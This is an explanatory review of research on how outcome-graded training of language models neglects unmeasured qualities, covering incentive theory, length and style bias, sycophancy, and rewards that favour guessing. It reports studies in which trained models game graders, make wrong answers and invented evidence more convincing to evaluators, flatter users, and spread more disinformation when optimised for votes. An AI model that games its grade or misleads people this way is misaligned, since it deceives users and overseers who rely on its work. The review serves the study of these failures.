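# Evidence that outcome-graded training neglects unmeasured qualities of work

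## Grading outcomes, and what incentive theory predicts

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, its developer adjusts it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of post-training now relies on grades. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is whatever produces the score, such as people's preferences, an answer key or a set of software tests. When the score depends only on the finished result, the process is outcome-graded training.

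A grade captures only some of what a user wants from the work. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, and an answer can match the key despite bad reasoning. The unmeasured qualities of the work are those that users value but the grader does not score. Training might make these qualities worse than they were before (a decline), improve them more slowly than the graded score (a lag), or improve them at the same pace. Economists had a theory of this problem for employees by the early 1990s, and several AI researchers have since adapted it to models.

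### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on grades shifts those probabilities.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a common method of training on graded outcomes called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

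*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses a rule-based checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else. If four of the 16 answers are right, the group's average is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a correct answer gets the same 1.73, including padding and false steps, whether the explanation is clear or confusing. Training therefore strengthens any habit that is more common in correct answers, useful or not. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training, even if half of the answers are barely readable.

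The algorithm limits the size of each update and applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek's run still optimized heavily for the graded outcome, with about 5.3 million graded answers over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. During that run, an experimental model named R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

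### What the common graders leave out

When no mechanical check exists, developers grade by human preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method (RLHF). A developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects people's choices between pairs of answers and uses them to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like any new answer. Reinforcement learning then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. These scores omit whatever the raters miss or lack time to check, such as a confident factual error. Lambert calls the signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that developers can over-optimise it.

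A proxy for human judgment can itself be based on a model's judgments. To train its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the winning and losing answers for length so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones. The reward model scored only the final summary, so the helpfulness grade did not cover the reasoning before it.

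For mathematics and similar subjects, developers can use an answer key instead. Training against a mechanical check like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). R1-Zero had to put its final answer in a fixed place, where a program compared it with the key, and the developers did not constrain its reasoning. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Under the 1 and −1 scheme, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

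Test suites do the same job for code. They run the program on prepared cases and report how it did. The program's structure, its behaviour on other inputs and the work it leaves for the next programmer do not affect the result.

DeepSeek used all of these graders on one model family, with answer keys and tests for reasoning tasks and reward models for general conversation and safety. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts to explain why a developer's attempt to write a fuller grade usually falls short. The parties to a contract leave out what nobody can observe, and also what they could observe but could not verify at a reasonable cost.

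### Pay for one task, effort on another

The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, at a private cost that depends on all the efforts together. The employer benefits from every task but can usefully measure only some, and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on what it can measure. The worker adds effort to each task until the cost of one more unit equals the commission it earns.

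A higher commission on the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one if the two are substitutes, meaning that work on one makes work on the other harder. It adds effort to the unmeasured task if they are complements, meaning that work on one makes work on the other easier.

Their leading illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills and miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best commission on the tested skill:

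α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the tested and the untested skill. C₁₂ is how much effort on one skill raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each skill's own marginal cost rises. The denominator accounts for risk, where r is the teacher's dislike of an uncertain income and σ² is the noise in the test scores. If the teacher does not mind risk, r is zero and the denominator is 1. If both skills are also worth 1 and their costs do not interact, the best commission is 1, the full value of the tested skill. It drops to 0.5 if C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and to zero if the two are equal, even with a perfectly accurate test. If the skills are complements, with C₁₂ at minus half of C₂₂, the best commission rises to 1.5.

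Pay is muted because an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by lowering the reward for whatever competes with it, and only the second way works when nobody can measure the task. The paper's example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder will put in a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and does not much mind how to divide it, so without a bonus the builder follows the owner's wishes. With even a small punctuality bonus, the builder puts all the effort into finishing on time, and the job is worth nothing to the owner.

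That result depends mainly on two assumptions, that the two activities compete one for one for the same attention and that the builder will do some work without a bonus. If either assumption fails, a bonus can be worth paying, so the theory predicts neglect only under stated conditions. Classroom evidence can test whether those conditions hold for teachers. In model training, the closest equivalent to muted pay is to train less strongly, or for less time, on the grader's scores. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model gets a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task.

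### The same argument with an AI as the worker

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, March 2026) applies the multitask model to trained AI systems. Its main result assumes that output quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the system divides a finite budget of resources, B, among the dimensions.

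They then describe the system as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities. Here w is the weight the designer truly places on a quality, r is the weight the grade places on it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which behaviour follows the grade instead of the designer's real aims. The effective weight of a graded quality is λr + (1 − λ)w, which falls to (1 − λ)w if the quality is ungraded. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true weight. It equals 1 − λ for every ungraded quality, the lowest value in the system.

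The system divides its effort so that one more unit yields the same weighted gain on every quality. Suppose an ungraded quality received more effort than in the ideal division. Because its index is the lowest, every other quality would also have to receive more than its ideal share, and the total would exceed the budget. Every ungraded quality therefore receives less effort than in the ideal division.

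In a small example, the designer values two qualities equally, each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 1. The ideal division gives half the effort to each, so each quality is 0.707 and the total is 1.414. If only one is graded, with r = 1 and λ = 0.8, the effective weights become 1 and 0.2. Each quality is proportional to its effective weight, so the graded quality rises to 0.981, the ungraded one falls to 0.196, and the total falls to 1.177.

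| Budget | Division of effort | Graded quality | Ungraded quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideal | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 1 | Under the grade | 0.981 | 0.196 | 1.177 |
| 13 | Ideal | 2.550 | 2.550 | 5.099 |
| 13 | Under the grade | 3.536 | 0.707 | 4.243 |

The lower half of the table shows what happens when the system also becomes more capable. If it began at the ideal division with a budget of 1, the ungraded quality returns to its original level at a budget of 13 and exceeds it with larger budgets, but it is still only a fifth of the graded quality. The budget needed to recover depends heavily on the weights, and falls to 2.5 if the effective weight is 0.5 instead of 0.2. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, prove something similar for a language model that maximises a reward function under a compute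 budget, where a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can elicit but doesn't change the available mixes of qualities. An improvement in an unmeasured quality since the last model is therefore not evidence that grading left it unharmed.

The index ranks qualities sensibly, but it is a poor threshold. Wang and Huang also state that a graded quality with an index below 1 receives less effort than is ideal. But if the grade's weight in the example is halved to r = 0.5, the graded quality has an index of 0.6 and still receives 0.9 of the budget, against an ideal of 0.5. Whether a quality receives too much or too little effort depends on its weight relative to the other qualities.

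The premises deserve more doubt than the proof, because the paper assumes them without measuring them. Wang and Huang present them as claims that no alignment researcher should deny, and nobody will dispute the premise that computation is finite. But the proof also needs effort on one quality to come at the expense of another, and it is far from obvious that a brief answer or an honest "I don't know" uses up anything that accuracy requires. Wang and Huang do allow that an ungraded quality can improve along with a graded one when the same work produces both, which weakens the effect. It is also an open question whether a trained model has any counterpart to a worker's cost of effort. One result from DeepSeek does suggest a trade-off, as performance dropped slightly when it added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.

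The theorem also requires that some qualities carry no weight in the grade, which finite evaluation does not guarantee. A grade can be a single number and still give every quality its proper weight, in which case nothing is distorted. How often grades leave qualities out is an empirical question. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, and they leave experiments to future work.

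*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an earlier model that predicts more severe neglect because it has no equivalent of 1 − λ. The system optimises only the attributes in its objective, within a limit on what is feasible overall, and if it converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality, while the designer also cares about content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off, then falls as the system keeps shifting resources away from the two omitted attributes. A study that stops training early could therefore miss the decline.

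### Left out, penalised or over-rewarded

Effective weights also help distinguish three situations that look alike from outside. In the simplest, the grade gives a quality no weight, as is roughly the case for the readability of code graded by a test suite. Only competition for resources can hurt readability here, so it may fall, hold steady or improve, depending on whether it is a substitute for passing the tests or a complement to it.

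A grade can also penalise a quality. The answer key that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer penalises admissions of ignorance, because abstaining always scores −1 and a guess sometimes scores 1. Wang and Huang assume that all of the grade's weights are positive, but their formula extends easily to negative ones. With λ at 0.8 and a true weight of 1, a grade weight of −0.25 reduces the effective weight to zero. The system then abandons the quality, and no increase in the budget restores it. This decline does not come from scarcity, and greater ability alone cannot turn it into a lag.

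The remaining possibility is that the grade over-rewards a feature that merely accompanies good work. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model fitted to people's choices may end up rewarding length itself, at the expense of brevity. Lambert lists this length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. Wang and Huang explain sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, in the same way. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward model puts too much weight on satisfaction and too little on accuracy, and candour suffers.

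None of these is quite reward hacking in the usual sense, which involves cheating the grader, for example by tampering with the tests. A model that writes ugly but working code has done what the grader checked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, groups both under one heading but treats under-investment in unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism, and warns against combining it with the exploitation of tests or learned rewards in a single rate. Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" for the under-investment itself, so their title implies a broader result than they prove.

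### What it takes to blame the grade

To show that a grade caused neglect, a researcher needs to measure the same model before and after training. Comparing different models mixes the grader's effect with the effects of their other differences. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, and calls the evidence suggestive. That caution is right because DeepSeek trained both models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the comparison is not a before-and-after test, and because the benchmark counts exploits, which are weak evidence of neglected work.

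A drop in some other quality is evidence of neglect only if the grade itself goes up. Otherwise, training has not optimised anything, and the drop more likely reflects an unstable run or a general loss of ability.

The next element is an audit measure, which assesses the quality in question and plays no part in the training score. This independence is easy to lose. If the same judging model supplies both the grade and the audit, both will have the same blind spots. Because the theory allows value to rise before it falls, several audits during training are more informative than one at the end.

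The hardest part of showing that outcome grading causes neglect is usually ruling out other causes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, as one would expect if the grader ignored the reasoning. But DeepSeek traces these problems to the base model's multilingual training data, and a base model may write badly before any grading. The cleanest control is a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on the same questions, that differs only in whether the grade includes the quality being studied. If a gap in that quality opens between the copies as the grade rises, the grader is the most likely cause.

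Nadaf (2026) proposes a sharper version in the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models. The library implements the distortion index with the scale reversed, so that 1 marks a quality the evaluation misses entirely. The experimenter would deliberately omit one quality from a reward model's training, use the index to predict which quality is at risk, train a language model against that reward model, and check whether the predicted quality is the one that degrades. In April 2026, the paper listed this experiment as still to be run.

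## Human approval as the grade: length, format, tone and honesty

Nadaf's proposed experiment would deliberately leave a quality out of a reward model, which ordinary RLHF can do by accident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores. The first is the score the developer wants, which careful experts with unlimited time would give. The second comes from people with only a few minutes, and earlier work cited in the paper found such people approving flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. The third is the reward model's prediction of the second, and the training algorithm uses only this one.

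The reward model can add a distortion of its own. It gives each answer a number, R, and developers usually fit the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. The data record which answer won but usually not why, so any feature that winning answers tend to share can raise the score. Extra length is one of the easiest of these features to produce.

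### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time, on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack used upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites instead of direct comparisons. For each conversation in RLCD, a model had written one reply when prompted for a good answer and another when prompted for a bad one.

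| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
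| Win rate against the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so length did not explain about 2% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bands held answers from both models. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths stayed closer and the figure was 15%. On Stack about half the gain remained within bands, perhaps because the starting answers were already near the length limit.

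The WebGPT data favored longer answers only mildly, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each pair during training. It stayed close to zero on most pairs. The pairs on which the models became confident were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes came from picking the longer answer.

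They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. This did about as well as the learned reward, as the last two rows of the table show. A panel of language models simulating human annotators judged these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues concede that the panel may favour long answers. To check this, they had it judge the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer (141 tokens) than the answers of the model trained on length (118). Training for length must therefore have changed something else there, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. On Stack the longest of eight won 57% of the time, so the panel's preference for length could account for nearly all of the improvement.

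The same models wrote longer answers after training than before, so their brevity declined. There is also evidence about the cause. Changes to the optimisation step shortened the answers but never returned them to their original length. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues also rebalanced the comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often. The resulting model's answers were 148 tokens long, shorter than the original 203, and beat the standard model's answers 57% of the time. Rebalancing did little on RLCD, where the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. These results don't establish that the longer answers were worse, since extra length can carry extra information and no human judged the answers.

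More recent evidence shows that the problem persists but doesn't measure its size. In March 2026, Wang and Huang listed length gaming and format manipulation among the failures that researchers still document in state-of-the-art systems. DeepSeek matched winning and losing answers for length, which suggests that in 2025 a leading developer still expected a reward model to pick up a length bias from raw comparisons. Singhal's percentages may be well out of date, and updating them would require repeating his analysis on a current model.

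Formatting affects the score in a similar way. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The standard ranking estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control", which also accounts for the length of the answers and their headings, bold text and lists, to estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike. Some models changed rank. The adjustment shows an association between style and votes, but it may also remove some real quality, since a well-organised answer can be easier to use.

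In April 2025 Meta advertised a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one the public could download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published about 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, and their early analysis pointed to style and tone as important factors. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. This evidence is only suggestive, because Meta did not fully describe how the two versions' training differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from optimising for votes.

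### Length that comes from the algorithm

The training algorithm can also make models wordier. In the GRPO example in the previous section, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. The standard form of GRPO divides this advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, so the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only 0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

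*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this bias as a possible cause of progressively longer incorrect answers and proposes a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that uses fewer tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias. In its experiment with a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from right answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on post-training, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

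This explanation cannot account for Singhal's results, because his models trained with PPO and the length of their answers followed the reward model's scores. It matters more for newer systems. If a developer uses a reward model's scores in GRPO, both the grader and the formula could make answers longer, since the formula dilutes the penalty for any below-average answer as that answer gets longer. Only a comparison of both formulas under the same grader would separate the two effects. When answers grow longer during training on answer keys, this is even weaker evidence that training neglects brevity, because longer reasoning may help a model reach the right answer.

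### Assured wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what a single approval score captures. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, a result relevant to a model's willingness to abstain. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) than about refusals (0.94), possibly because checking facts takes more work than spotting a refusal.

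In their next experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers believed they contained more.

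The experimenters set the tone of the answers, so this is better evidence than a correlation alone. But the instructions also changed the answers' content, and the expert judgments came from the researchers themselves, who acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. Across all outputs, assertiveness and overall rating correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confident wording raised the ratings or better answers sounded more confident.

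The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that, at any given quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF on a large body of preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models in their study. They call this evidence preliminary. It shows only a correlation, because they compared different companies' models rather than the same model before and after RLHF.

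OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares one model before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, not the tone of its prose. A model is well calibrated if the answers it rates as 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, and the post-trained version was much less so. This result covers only one model, and it does not show that human approval caused the decline, because post-training involves several steps whose effects the report does not separate.

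### Making wrong answers convincing

Hosking's models wrote assertively because they were instructed to. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval would make wrong answers more persuasive when nobody had asked for that. In reading comprehension, their models chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their choice. In programming, the models had to write Python solutions that passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

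Wen and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on examples of each task and then applied RLHF. For reading comprehension they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they first watched how people check code. Their subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, while the human judges' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63.

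Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which model had written them. Readers had three minutes per answer and students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The students could write and run their own tests.

| Task and grader | Rise in human approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
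|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column compares errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF, as the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on its programs from before RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues read the answers and found that both versions invented evidence, but that the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled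 logic, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the same kind of model for true correctness instead of approval. Correctness went up, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less than it had when the reward was approval. Under the approval reward, correctness appears to have lagged behind approval, and the programs appear to have become less readable. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, did not vary the skill of the evaluators, and asked them only whether answers were right or wrong.

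Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised the most serious objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the published code and found that the reading-comprehension model had seen only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Using GPT-4o's judgment, they estimated that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from that portion. The reward models had not seen the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

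Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments, reading comprehension with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both the model and the grader the full passage, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not all of the difference between the two studies.

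*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the LessWrong forum, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full-length texts. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time cannot check a long source either.

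That defence is reasonable for some uses, such as a busy reader approving a summary of a document that nobody has opened. But the reading experiment can still show only so much, because the model had no way to be accurate and the grader had no way to check, which left almost nothing to improve except persuasion. In the repaired version, accuracy and approval seem to have risen together, since reading the passage helped with both. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors also became harder to spot.

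The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a limit of 384 tokens on each solution may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment with the flaws corrected.

### Agreement with the user

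Chandna and colleagues accept the broader claim that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. They add that this has already happened in products, where the approval came from users rather than hired annotators. Flattery is the best-known form of such misleading behaviour.

Sycophancy may originate in the human comparisons used to train language models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human preferences that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had collected to train helpful assistants. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched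 the user's beliefs. This is a correlation in the training data, and a language model may or may not learn from it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the same question in three preference datasets, using a grader that also considers whether agreement was warranted. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The preference for agreement was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can contain local pressure to agree, whose strength and direction depend on the topic, the user, the annotation method and whether the user is right. Its results do not support a general claim that human preferences teach flattery.

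Training on users' feedback can push a model harder toward flattery. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering and validated users' doubts and anger. In an account published in early May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI judged that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Offline tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery.

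In the terms of Wang and Huang's model, the new signal reduced the relative weight of candour in the grade. The claim that the grade caused the decline rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis. Comparing this one product before and after the update suggests the same cause, but OpenAI changed other things in that update and did not publish an experiment that isolated the new reward.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

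Approval can also take the form of a purchase, a vote or a click. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, each chose one. The simpler of the two training methods fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

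El and Zou audited the results by having another model, GPT-4o, compare messages about 1,024 new items per task with the source material. In the table, which covers the simpler method, the win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its starting version. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

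| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

The election results fit the theory best, since both models won more votes and produced more disinformation. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number flagged rose from about 17 to about 41. Llama's posts gained engagement while their disinformation fell. The sales evidence is weak. Qwen's pitches became less accurate but sold no better, so it is doubtful that optimising for sales caused the drop in accuracy. Llama's pitches sold better with almost no change in accuracy.

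The paper's abstract pairs figures from different runs, which makes the trade-off look tidier. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales from the simpler method beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the method that also predicted the audience's thoughts. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The percentages for harm are relative increases. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.66% of Qwen's posts to 4.79%, under the method that predicted the audience's thoughts.

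El and Zou repeated the study with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. The trained models again won more contests. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales increased on average, although most of the individual changes in misrepresentation were within the variation between repeated audits. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. El and Zou conclude that the effect holds across audiences but varies in strength with the audience and the kind of harm.

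El and Zou measured the same models before and after training, and in several of these runs honesty declined while the graded outcome rose. This happened even though they instructed the models to stay truthful. However, the study lacks a copy of each model trained in the same way on randomly picked messages, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning on a model's own writing, regardless of the grade. The audit seems fairly sound, since GPT-4o's flags for misrepresentation, disinformation and populism agreed with human labels about 90% of the time on a sample of 100 messages.

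The buyers, voters and readers were simulated, and El and Zou checked only the sales result with people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulation's 55.9% for the same model. They chose between two descriptions without seeing the product. El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from real users might be less harmful, because real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims, but they leave testing this to future work.

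## Answer keys as the grade: guessing and weak reasoning

Grading against an answer key gives no credit for a persuasive tone, so the polished wrong answers that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators would score zero. But it also gives no credit for honestly expressing doubt or for the steps that lead to an answer. There is fairly strong evidence that training on answer keys harms abstention and the readability of solutions, and weaker evidence that it harms the soundness of the reasoning.

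### Why a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and writing "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

If a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" still earns 0, a guess earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when

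p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The penalty discourages guessing only if abstaining avoids it. Under the 1 and −1 scheme in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, abstaining also scores −1, so guessing raises the expected score at any probability above zero.

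A model might know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It would get 60 right and none wrong if it abstained on the other 40, or about 64 right and 36 wrong if it guessed. Guessing therefore scores higher, about 64 to 60, when the grade counts only right answers, but abstaining scores higher, 60 to about 28, when each wrong answer also loses a point.

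The grade penalises abstention rather than just failing to measure it, so the pressure to guess doesn't depend on effort being scarce. Writing "I don't know" takes less work than a solution, and a model with effort to spare would still lose points for it.

Under GRPO, an "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer, but only if another attempt at the same question is right. Training therefore discourages abstention only on questions that the model sometimes solves. Only an experiment can settle whether the habit of always answering then spreads to questions that nobody could answer.

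### Benchmarks that favour the guesser

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the same arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare models. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine score this way and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

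Benchmark scores are not usually used to adjust a model's weights, so they influence a model less directly than training grades do. Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, and so end up selecting models that guess. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most evaluations encourage guessing.

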